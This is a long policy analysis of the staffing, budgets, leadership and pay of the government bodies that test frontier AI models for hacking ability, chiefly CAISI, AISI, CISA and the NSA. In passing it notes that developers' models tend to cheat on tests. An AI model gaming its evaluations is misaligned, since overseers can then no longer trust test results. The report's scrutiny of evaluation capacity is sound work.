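A loan provides a third of the centre's money this year. When it runs out, the centre's budget will return to $10 million unless Congress increases the appropriation. That makes the loan a weak basis for permanent jobs, and a cautious manager would probably spend it on computing or short contracts. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

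The best available estimate of CAISI's size comes from Transformer, which reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff. AISI has 100 technical staff, so CAISI has about 30 if the comparison covers only technical staff. CAISI's total could be higher if the comparison also includes AISI's policy and operations staff.

Transformer put the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, which works out to nearly twice as much per staff member. Grants to outside researchers explain some of the gap. CAISI may also receive some services from NIST that its own budget doesn't show.

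These staff numbers are another reason to be careful with counts of completed work. The American centre has perhaps a third of AISI's staff. Its 40 evaluations and AISI's 30 models are much more likely to be counts of different things than evidence that the Americans are about four times as productive per person.

CAISI has a lot to do for its size. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations, security research, voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competitors. Yet none of its six teams was hiring on 30 September 2026. The only opening on NIST's careers page was a research associateship with the Applied Systems team, which studies how people use AI in real settings.

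This may be because the teams were full or the centre had no money for more people. The date was also the last day of the US financial year, when an agency may not yet know its next budget. The centre may also approach candidates privately. The page is good evidence that an outside cyber specialist could not apply for an advertised job at CAISSI that day, but weak evidence of a lasting hiring freeze. Even so, the Associated Press reported in November that people had left the centre. If it was not replacing them, it was shrinking while its workload grew.

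### Six times or eight times

The Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which seems to contradict Transformer's "almost six times". Most of the difference comes from the loan. In October 2026 Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the possible comparisons are:

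| AISI's annual budget | Against $10 million (no loan) | Against $15 million (half the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million, about $89 million | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million, about $81 million | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

Transformer's ratio fits the £66 million budget with the loan included, while the Associated Press's fits the £60 million budget without it. The exchange rate explains very little of the difference between the ratios, because the pound would have to rise by more than a third to account for it.

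For 2026/27, the better comparison is £60 million against $15 million, a ratio of about 5.4, because the centre can spend the loan now. The ratio of eight better reflects lasting funding. Neither ratio includes the new £120 million. If AISI's budget rises to £90–100 million, it will be 12 to 13 times CAISSI's appropriation.

These ratios also exaggerate the difference between the two countries, because CAISI is only one of the American agencies involved in testing. AISI's budget is eight times the size of CAISI's, but it also pays for research on subjects such as AI's influence on people's views, so it doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much cyber testing.

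### Two directors in four months

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its work. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and his departure was public by 20 July (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Nobody gave a reason at the time (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also been acting director of CAISI. Because CAISI reports directly to the NIST director, one person now both runs the centre and supervises it, while also running the rest of a large standards agency.

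Testing continued, and three days after Fall's departure became public, the centre and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3. Specialists can evidently finish a test without a permanent director, but they are more likely to need one to argue for a bigger budget, negotiate with a developer, or persuade a good candidate to leave a company.

Burns's removal may also deter future applicants, many of whom will have worked for AI companies. AISI's leadership has included former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on model alignment at OpenAI. If people can lose the job within a week because their former employer has fallen out of favour, some of the best-qualified candidates will hesitate to apply. Transformer wrote that if Congress put CAISI's role into law, the added stability might help it attract talent.

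### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by *The Information*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

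In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. This may be the same change or a looser version of it, and it is unclear how many people have moved.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise technical judgements and the centre might soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

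Good evidence supports the worry about the centre's independence, but the problem began before the move. While the centre still answered to the Commerce Department, the White House removed a director in April and the administration halted publication in June, so its place in that department had given it little protection. Reporting directly to the White House could still make things worse, because an official who disliked a result would no longer have to go through another department to change it.

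The hope for more influence is also reasonable, since the centre's results seem to have had little effect on the June decision on export controls. Decision-makers might listen more to officials who work beside them. The hope for more money is less well supported, since the Associated Press still put the budget at $10 million in November.

The move would also take three senior people away from planning tests and checking results whenever they brief the White House. If CAISSI has about 30 technical staff, those three are a tenth of the total and probably have a larger share of its experience.

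### What a headcount hides

Cyber misuse is one of the seven research areas AISI lists. If AISI's 100 technical staff were spread evenly across them, about 14 would work on cyber. The same calculation for CAISI's six teams gives about five. The real numbers could easily be double or half these, because institutes don't divide staff evenly and people help other teams, but the estimates are still more informative than the totals. A cyber team of five would have to borrow people to match the ten experts XBOW put on Mythos Preview, and it would struggle to test two major models in the same month.

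A staff total would be even harder to interpret for the EU AI Office. As a regulator, it needs lawyers and policy officials as well as engineers, so a large staff could include few people able to test a model. But a small technical team might not mean the office lacks capacity, since it can appoint independent experts. A useful count would include employees who can run or check a cyber test and outside experts the office could call on at short notice.

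Length of service matters because much of the knowledge is specific to the job, such as how a particular cyber range breaks or how a developer's models tend to cheat. AISI is too young to have many long-serving staff. If it had grown steadily from nothing and nobody had ever left, its average technical employee would have had about 14 months' service in March 2026. Replacing people who left would have lowered the average.

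A staff total also counts a recent graduate the same as someone who has spent ten years breaking into networks. AISI says its technical staff come from leading industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, which could describe either person. If AISI lost its best range designer and hired two junior engineers, its headcount would rise, but AISI would probably take longer to produce its next range.

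## Staff at CISA, the NSA and the defence and energy laboratories

The US order of June 2026 gave the main roles in cyber testing to agencies far larger than AISI or CAISI. CISA has more than 2,000 employees and the NSA has tens of thousands, but nearly all of them do other work. A cyber team the size of AISI's, roughly estimated at 14 people, would be less than 1 per cent of CISA's staff. CISA's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a good test team, even if that headcount falls by a thousand.

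### CISA's losses since January 2025

CISA shrank from about 3,400 people before the second Trump administration to about 2,200 in June 2026, a fall of 35 per cent. CyberScoop reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave Congress these figures. They are consistent with the count of 2,341 employees that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, gave a House subcommittee in February (Gottumukkala, 2026, *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*).

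The people who left included many key experts in areas such as AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which did not give a number or describe their work. As early as April 2025, two people familiar with the plans expected significant cuts at CISA's National Risk Management Center, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). The centre leads CISA's assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, so it is one of the agency's few offices with relevant experience. Officials were still deciding whom to cut, and CISA eventually lost about 1,000 people, fewer than the 1,300 then planned.

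Experienced managers have kept leaving. One was David Stern, whom Greig (2026) describes in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* as the driving force behind CISA's programme for warning organisations about ransomware. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that in October 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who ran the agency's response to software vulnerabilities, was preparing to leave after nearly six years.

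CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Gottumukkala lost the acting post in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Nick Andersen, whom Horizon counts as the third acting director, replaced him. President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

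### A plan to grow and a budget to shrink

Mullin wants CISA to have about 2,800 people, 600 more than in June. He expected the rebuilding to take "probably" a year and said it depended on having a confirmed director who could choose his own staff, according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee*. Since the nomination came in November, a year from confirmation would run to the end of 2027 at the earliest. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about sixfold during that year.

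CISA has gone ahead with some hiring without a director. In September Andersen said that about 250 recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). His priorities were the operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, along with regional field staff. He did not mention AI testing, although the cybersecurity division could hire for it.

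Mullin also said that CISA was "about half-staffed", although in June, by his own figures, the agency had 79 per cent of the people he wanted.

The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would instead remove nearly 900 more posts from CISA, according to a letter that Representative Walkinshaw's office (2026) published. Greig puts the cut in funding at more than $700 million. If all of those posts were filled, CISA would fall to about 1,300 employees, 1,500 below Mullin's target, but many may already be vacant. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told lawmakers in June that he was willing to work with Mullin on restaffing, CyberScoop (2026) reported. But a specialist who could work for a company instead could reasonably hesitate to join an agency while the White House is proposing to abolish posts there.

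In a letter dated 20 August, five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study the cuts at CISA. The GAO replied that it was still deciding whether to do so. The lawmakers asked how CISA's workforce and programmes have changed, what data it uses to plan its staffing, and whether its hiring strategy fits its mission. They did not ask about AI, so even a thorough answer might not establish whether CISA can test an AI model.

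### What CISA can bring to the benchmark

CISA probably has no team that runs model evaluations itself. Horizon names two parts of the agency that work on AI, the risk centre and a cybersecurity division initiative for cooperating with AI companies, and does not describe either as testing models. In June Andersen listed the government's AI security work as helping developers secure their models, using AI to defend networks, and helping businesses and state governments manage AI. He promised that CISA would take part in all of it, but the list did not include measuring how well a model can hack. CISA could still have an evaluation team, since a small one could easily go unmentioned and some of the work is classified.

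CISA, which previously lacked access to Mythos Preview, obtained the model some time after April, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*, which relays a Defense One report. It is unclear whether CISA uses the model to look for flaws in government systems or to study what the model can do. Only the second use would be an evaluation, though either would give staff practice with the model.

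The agency can still contribute to the classified benchmark without its own testers, because it knows which software flaws attackers use in practice. It lists them publicly in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, to which it added 257 entries between January 2025 and February 2026. Benchmark designers could use that knowledge to choose tasks that resemble real attacks, but they could not simply copy the entries, because they are public. Cerkovnik's departure is a particular loss because she helped oversee this tracking.

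The benchmark also has to compete with CISA's other new duties. Under the June order, the agency must issue binding instructions on securing civilian federal networks, expand programmes that supply AI tools for defence, and help the Treasury set up its clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. These jobs have visible deadlines and users who will complain if they are late. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026) that CISA in "a back seat" was probably the best anyone could hope for.

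In February CISA planned to keep only 888 of its 2,341 employees at work if a lapse in funding caused a shutdown, and Gottumukkala testified that the agency would stop developing new technical capabilities. Work on the benchmark would probably stop too, unless officials judged it essential to protecting life or property.

### The NSA's hidden numbers

The NSA keeps its staff total secret so that foreign adversaries cannot work out how the United States divides its spying resources. The best public figure is about 39,000 civilian and military employees, from a 2024 document on a Maryland state website. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) cites three unnamed sources for the agency's loss of about 2,000 staff during 2025. If both figures are right, that was about 5 per cent of the workforce, a much smaller share than CISA lost.

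The 5 per cent could still include people the agency badly needs for testing. Some of those who left took deferred resignation offers, which let employees stop working early and keep drawing pay for a set period. Such offers appeal most to people who can easily find another job, such as specialists in AI and computer security. Nobody has published a breakdown by skill, so the effect on model testing could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

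The NSA also went through a leadership crisis in 2025. The administration fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April, and Lieutenant General William Hartman then served as acting director while also leading US Cyber Command. Nextgov/FCW reported low morale and the departure of other senior officials. General Joshua Rudd held both posts by June 2026. The agency planned to reorganise into five mission centres from October, with AI among their subjects (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Reorganisations take up managers' time, and this one came just as the new testing programme was starting.

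Staff also need computers approved for classified work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May 2026 a shortage of advanced chips on classified cloud networks was making it harder for the NSA and CIA to test and use the newest AI models. A benchmark that has to run on such a network could therefore be delayed even if the agency has enough testers.

### The AI Security Center

The NSA's best-known AI team is the AI Security Center, which the agency announced in 2023 and has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to SecurityWeek, it grew out of an NSA study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, wanted it to contribute to evaluation methods, guidelines and risk frameworks.

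The centre's main job is protecting AI systems. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines this as keeping them from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers training data, models and the software around them. A cyber-capability evaluation instead measures how much damage a model could do to other people's systems. Both jobs need people who think like attackers, but someone good at preventing model theft may never have built a cyber range.

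The page lists the centre as part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and other companies, but gives no staff number. Even a published total would be a poor measure of evaluation capacity, because many of the centre's staff presumably write guidance and deal with companies. The centre works with CAISI on evaluations and, according to Horizon, also supplies experts to a joint effort with Cyber Command on how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems.

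Its public work with CAISSI has been mostly advice. In October 2026 the two centres, CISA and others issued guidance on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026). This is reasonable evidence that staff at the three bodies can cooperate, though writing guidance takes different skills from running a test. That cooperation matters because, under the June order, their parent agencies are expected to work together on a harder task.

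There is some evidence that the NSA does much more in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also says that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models. The article names no source for either claim. The second is probably too strong, given CAISI's record of evaluations, but it may be true that only the NSA could put many more people on an urgent problem at short notice.

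The NSA also gains relevant experience from its own operations. According to Defense One, officials told The New York Times that the agency was experimentally using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These staff are doing much of what an elicitation team does, but on real networks, which no cyber range fully reproduces. However, they are busy, and the agency may not want to take them off operations to write benchmark tasks.

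### Should an intelligence agency run the tests?

The argument for the NSA is that it has people and information that a civilian agency would struggle to get. It already employs skilled hackers with clearances, and it has the intelligence on foreign attackers that testers need to interpret a model's score. It can also store the results securely, which matters because a report explaining exactly how a model broke into a well-defended network could help others do the same.

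OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for the work and said a strong role for the centre would help international cooperation. Companies have an interest in this outcome, because CAISI works by consent and cannot designate a model. Still, foreign governments and companies would probably find it easier to share results with a standards agency than with a spy agency.

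A developer may also have no way to contest the NSA's decision about its model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objecting that the agency designates models "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". If a test found a serious problem and the agency withheld the details, the developer might release the model without fixing it.

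The NSA's operations also create a conflict of interest. If the NSA uses a model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, it has a reason to keep that ability secret, but the owners of similar networks in the United States need to know about it. The agency faced the same conflict long before AI, whenever it found a software flaw that it could either report or use.

Civilian users would normally hear about such dangers from CISA. But Greig reports that industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator the agency had become less responsive since the cuts. CISA's staff losses make it riskier to rely on the NSA for testing, because the results may not reach the hospitals and water companies that need them.

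A recent case offers some support to both sides. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that this stayed secret for months, and that the NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidelines in early December, sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA can therefore warn civilians when it decides to, but companies outside the discussions lost months of preparation time. The developers' own researchers made the discovery, so it is not evidence that the NSA's tests are good.

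Britain has avoided some of this argument by giving the tests to AISI, a civilian institute with close links to GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre. The United States could do something similar by lending NSA staff to CAISI. The tests would still draw on the NSA's skill and classified knowledge, and a civilian body could publish what is safe to release. But CAISI would depend on the NSA's willingness to lend good people.

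The time limit makes staffing harder whichever agency does the testing. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and the final version gives it up to 30. If a test still takes the same amount of labour, the agency needs about three times as many people working on it at once. Even then, adding people to a complicated test rarely speeds it up in proportion.

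### How the laboratories employ people

The energy laboratories can hire more freely than CISA or the NSA because most of their staff are not civil servants. At Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the government owns the facilities and pays a contractor to run them. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia, and groups that include the University of California run the other two. The contractor hires the scientists and sets their pay, and the Energy Department reimburses the cost. Federal pay grades and hiring procedures do not apply to these employees, so a manager who finds a good exploit writer can make an offer without a civil service competition.

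This freedom has limits. The department reviews what it reimburses, so a laboratory cannot simply match an AI company's offer. New staff still need clearances for classified work. Much of a laboratory's research is funded project by project, so a test team lasts only as long as its funding. The laboratories can work for other agencies, so CISA or the Treasury could in principle hire one to build part of the benchmark.

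Defence research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute have a similar advantage, since their staff work for universities. The military services' own laboratories, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, lack this advantage because they employ civil servants. Neither group has a public record of testing frontier models comparable to AISI's.

### From nuclear tests to cyber tests

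In AI evaluation, the energy laboratories are best known for their nuclear work. In 2024, the Department of Energy worked with Anthropic in a Top Secret environment to examine whether a model would reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. The laboratories were well suited to this because hardly anyone else can legally judge whether an answer about weapon design is correct and dangerous.

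Some of that experience carries over to cyber testing. The laboratories know how to run a commercial model on a classified network, and they have long practice designing experiments. But a weapons physicist cannot tell whether a model's exploit works, and judging a model's answer is much simpler than watching an agent move through a network for many hours.

The laboratories have their own cyber specialists. Sandia wrote minimega, a tool for running large simulated networks of virtual machines, which provides much of what a cyber range needs. In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by sending harmful commands to its controls, to show that a cyberattack could cause physical damage. This expertise would be especially useful for ranges that imitate industrial equipment, which AISI has found harder for models to finish than its simulated company network. The laboratories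 therefore look better placed to build such ranges than to test every new model within 30 days.

Officials have mostly considered these agencies and laboratories for evaluating risks other than cyber. In mid-2025, when CAISSI's future was uncertain, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Horizon thinks the laboratories could plausibly take on some of CAISSI's work if the centre shrinks. The laboratories have suitable buildings and hiring rules, but someone would still have to assemble a cyber team and pay for it over several years.

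DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is even less set up for routine testing. It has no laboratories, and its programme managers pay companies and universities to do research. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, competing teams built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. Horizon expects that DARPA may support research under NSPM-11 on evaluation methods and AI security. That research could give testers better tools in a few years, but DARPA has no standing team that could test a new model within a month.

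### Judging classified work from outside

The White House has kept the voluntary testing framework secret and will not disclose who has seen it or when companies will use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, has sued federal agencies over the lack of information about their model tests (Hale, September 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The lawsuit may produce some documents, but courts rarely order agencies to release properly classified ones.

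Some of this secrecy is justified, because published tasks lose their value and the choice of tasks could reveal which attacks the NSA knows about. There is less reason to hide basic statistics, such as the number of models tested and the average time a test takes. An adversary would learn little from these about how to attack anything, although the NSA might object that they show how much it spends on the work.

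Without such figures, outsiders can easily misread the evidence they do get. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not name them. Such a delay could mean that skilled testers found a real danger, or that a small team needed more time and officials preferred to be careful. The first explanation would suggest strong technical capacity and the second weak capacity, but outsiders cannot tell which is correct.

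Members of the congressional intelligence committees can see classified staffing figures, so they are in a better position to ask about the agencies' capacity. They would need technical advisers who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one, and the agencies are trying to hire the same people. Developers know how thorough the questions were when testers used their servers, but they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the NSA and may be reluctant to criticise its work.

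Tests after release are only a partial check on the NSA's verdict. AISI or a private company can measure how well a public model hacks, but outsiders cannot compare that result with the verdict unless the NSA or the developer discloses it. If the NSA wrongly cleared a dangerous model because the agency had too few testers, the public might learn of the danger from an attack without finding out that the NSA had missed it.

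## The pay gap with AI companies

The agencies and the AI companies want many of the same specialists. A mid-career evaluator could plausibly earn two to three times as much at an AI company as at AISI or CAISI, with shares making up more than half of the difference. Government pay is much closer to pay in ordinary cybersecurity jobs. Pay is therefore a bigger obstacle to hiring people with inside knowledge of frontier models than to hiring people who know how to break into networks.

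### Government pay scales

Most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team divides this range into five levels, each with a base salary and a technical allowance. At Level 5, the middle of the range, the base is £63,165 and the allowance is £41,835 to £51,835, for a total of £105,000 to £115,000. At the top level, the allowance makes up 47 per cent of the £145,000 total. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the allowance is part of normal pay and staff can spend it as they like.

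AISI's employer pension contribution is a generous 28.97 per cent, but AISI pays it only on base salary. For someone at Level 5 on £110,000, it is worth about £18,300 a year, compared with about £31,900 if AISI paid it on the full amount. The top two levels have the same base, so a promotion from £135,000 to £145,000 does not increase the contribution.

AISI's pay range does not seem to have risen for some time. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement for AISI has the same totals at every level but a Level 5 base of only £55,805. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling AI agents has a Level 5 base of £61,620 and the same totals. Civil service salaries normally go up, so the advertisement with the lowest base is probably the oldest. If so, AISI has cut the allowance by as much as it raised the base. A Level 5 employee would have gained about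 £2,100 a year in pension contributions but no extra cash, while prices kept rising.

Most US civil servants are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps each. The federal Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) caps salaries in the Washington area at $197,200. Employees in the top grade reach this cap at the sixth step, so the last four steps bring no raise. Without the cap, the tenth step would pay about $220,000. Rates rose by 1 per cent in January 2026, and My Federal Retirement, a private website, projects that they will not rise in 2027.

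NIST has its own pay bands, which tie pay to performance, but its cyber testers face the same ceiling. In February 2026, NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) advertisement offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a post at CAISI. Candidates needed experience in work such as exploit development or reverse engineering. CAISI's own version of the advertisement also required a current Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence. Defence contractors want people with that clearance too, so CAISI competes with them as well as with AI companies.

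AISI's top rate of £145,000 is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the US cap. Yet AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so the cap alone cannot explain why CAISI is so small. The cap probably limits staffing more in the United States, where AI companies have most of their staff and pay the most.

The EU AI Office recruited its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents in function group IV, which covers grades 13 to 18. Their gross pay is hard to compare with British or American salaries, because EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and many who move from another country receive an extra 16 per cent of basic pay. The contracts may be a bigger problem than the pay, because contract agents at the Commission's headquarters can normally stay for no more than six years. The office will therefore lose even specialists who are happy with their salary.

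### What other employers pay

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on measuring dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The salary alone is 2.8 times the US federal cap. People in much less senior jobs at AI companies also earn more than the government can pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs at these companies often receive total pay of twice the federal cap, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. At the 2026 cap, this would be about $394,000 and $986,000.

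The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. The figure comes from pay that employees report themselves on Levels.fyi, so the sample may not be typical. Neither estimate is specific to people who test models for hacking ability, and both organisations want Congress or the administration to spend more on government AI expertise, which gives them a reason to stress the gap. The policy institute also mentions reported offers of up to $1.5 billion from Meta, but those went to a few famous researchers and are irrelevant to most testers.

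Job advertisements can make the gap look smaller than it is. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires most employers to publish the salary range for each job they advertise, but not the value of any shares offered with it.

Ordinary cyber-security jobs pay much less than AI companies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of information security analysts at $124,910 in May 2024, close to the bottom of the range for the CAISSI post. An analyst who defends a company's network could get a rise by joining the centre. Specialists who can write exploits, the people CAISSI most needs, earn more than the median analyst, so the centre's pay is less attractive to them.

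British non-profits can pay less than AISI. The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent national security post at £57,000 to £62,000, plus an allowance for staff who hold the highest common level of British security clearance. AISI's lowest technical level starts at £65,000.

### An evaluator in London and one in Washington

Suppose a mid-career evaluator joins AISI at Level 5 on £110,000, and an AI company in London offers the same person a £185,000 salary, a £10,000 pension contribution and £100,000 a year in shares. The company's package is worth £295,000, about twice the US federal cap at $1.34 to the pound. London packages may well be smaller than American ones, in which case this example overstates the gap.

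The Washington evaluator earns $159,500 at CAISSI, the midpoint of the advertised range. The example assumes that the government also contributes 5 per cent of salary to a retirement savings account, the maximum for an employee who saves enough to get the full match. It leaves out the guaranteed federal pension because staff need five years' service to qualify, and the advertised appointment can be extended only up to four years. The AI company is assumed to pay $500,000, in line with the median above, made up of $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares, plus a $10,000 retirement contribution.

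All amounts are annual and before tax. They exclude cash bonuses and value the shares at their price when the company grants them.

| | AISI, London | AI company, London | CAISSI, Washington | AI company, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £110,000 | £185,000 | $159,500 | $300,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | £18,300 | £10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Equity | None | £100,000 | None | $200,000 |
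| Total | £128,300 | £295,000 | $167,500 | $510,000 |

The gap is £166,700 in London and $342,500 in Washington. Equity accounts for 60 per cent of the London gap and 58 per cent of the Washington gap. AISI's better pension makes up for only about £8,300 of the difference. Tax narrows the gap in take-home pay, since about half of the extra £75,000 in salary at the London company would go in income tax and National Insurance.

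How much of the gap comes from equity depends heavily on how the company divides its pay package. If equity made up a quarter of the $500,000, it would account for 36 per cent of the Washington gap, and if it made up half, it would account for 73 per cent.

A non-profit has no shares to offer. If it matched the companies' salaries and pension contributions, the gap with government pay would fall to £66,700 in London and $142,500 in Washington. A government could close much of that gap with a larger allowance. If the non-profit instead paid what the Turing Institute advertised, the London evaluator would earn about £50,000 more at AISI.

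The value of shares can also change enormously after a company grants them. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Existing shareholders gain less than this 225-fold increase because the company issues new shares as it raises money, but someone who turned down an Anthropic job in early 2023 may still have given up millions. A recruit today can't expect a similar rise, because it would make the company worth about $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The shares could also fall, and if they became worthless, the evaluator would be no better off than at the non-profit that matches company salaries.

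### Ways to pay more

AISI's allowance is the simplest of the special pay schemes. It raises the Level 5 evaluator's salary to 74 per cent above the base. AISI includes it in the initial offer, so candidates know what they will earn.

American agencies can add to an employee's salary in several ways, but most of these are also subject to a cap on total pay. According to the America First Policy Institute, an agency can give an employee an award of up to $10,000 a year, or $25,000 with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). It can also pay annual bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent if OPM agrees. A General Schedule employee's salary, awards and bonuses together could not exceed $250,600 in 2025.

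A 50 per cent bonus would add about $80,000 to the Washington evaluator's pay, closing more than half of the gap in salary but less than a quarter of the gap in total pay. If CAISI has about 30 technical staff, giving all of them the bonus would cost $2.4 million a year. That is nearly a quarter of the centre's appropriation, so it would need more money as well as permission to pay the bonuses.

OPM can authorise "critical position pay", which can exceed the normal maximum, for a few posts. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual rules and pay them more than others in comparable jobs. The policy institute wants Congress to let agency heads or their chief AI officers each hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. Twenty people would be a large addition to a cyber team that may have about five.

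The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent, has a Cyber Talent Management System that can pay salaries above the standard federal cap and was meant to speed up hiring. The higher pay is part of the salary, so employees don't depend on a supplement that the agency could withdraw. CAISI and the NSA can't use the system because they aren't part of DHS. Existing CISA staff can't simply transfer to it, which became a problem when CISA decided to end its retention payments.

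### The audit of CISA's retention payments

CISA's predecessor created the Cybersecurity Retention Incentive in 2015 to keep specialists who might otherwise leave for better-paid private jobs. Some employees received an extra 10 per cent of salary for the duties of their post, and others received an extra 20 to 25 per cent for skills shown through approved certifications.

In September 2025 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reported that CISA had managed the scheme badly. CISA spent more than $138 million on it from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. The audit began after a complaint that officials were knowingly approving payments to ineligible employees. MeriTalk reported its main findings:

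- CISA gave 348 people a total of $1.41 million in back pay that the rules did not allow.
- It paid 132 ineligible employees in posts that, according to senior CISA staff, did not require unique qualifications.
- Another 240 recipients worked in support offices, in roles not directly related to cyber security.
- Two officials who helped oversee approvals received the payments themselves.

Smalley reports in *DHS inspector general* that people without critical cyber skills received payments of $21,000 to $25,000 a year. CISA's personnel office kept no records of who received the payments or how much they got, so the auditors could not fully break down the spending. CISA accepted all eight of the auditors' recommendations.

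These figures do not support MeriTalk's conclusion that most of the money went to the wrong people. Even if all 372 people in the second and third groups had received $25,000 in each of the five years, the total would be $46.5 million, about a third of the spending. Poor records could be hiding more errors. Some of the disputed cases are also a matter of judgement. Employees told Cybersecurity Dive that people who write cyber strategy or explain ransomware to the public need to understand the subject too. Others at the agency agreed that staff with no connection to cyber work had abused the scheme.

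The audit is good evidence that CISA targeted the payments poorly, but much weaker evidence that the payments failed to keep specialists. Several employees told Cybersecurity Dive that the money was a big part of why they had stayed. They spoke anonymously and had an interest in keeping the payments, but their claim is plausible because losing a 25 per cent supplement cuts an employee's total pay by 20 per cent.

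CISA decided to end the scheme. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the agency planned to remove staff in non-cyber posts from it on 4 April 2026 and everyone else by 30 September. CISA called the payments a temporary measure and said it would rely on the Cyber Talent Management System instead. Two people familiar with the plan said that existing staff had to compete for posts in the new system from the start. One called the new system a much better programme but doubted that CISA could move everyone in time.

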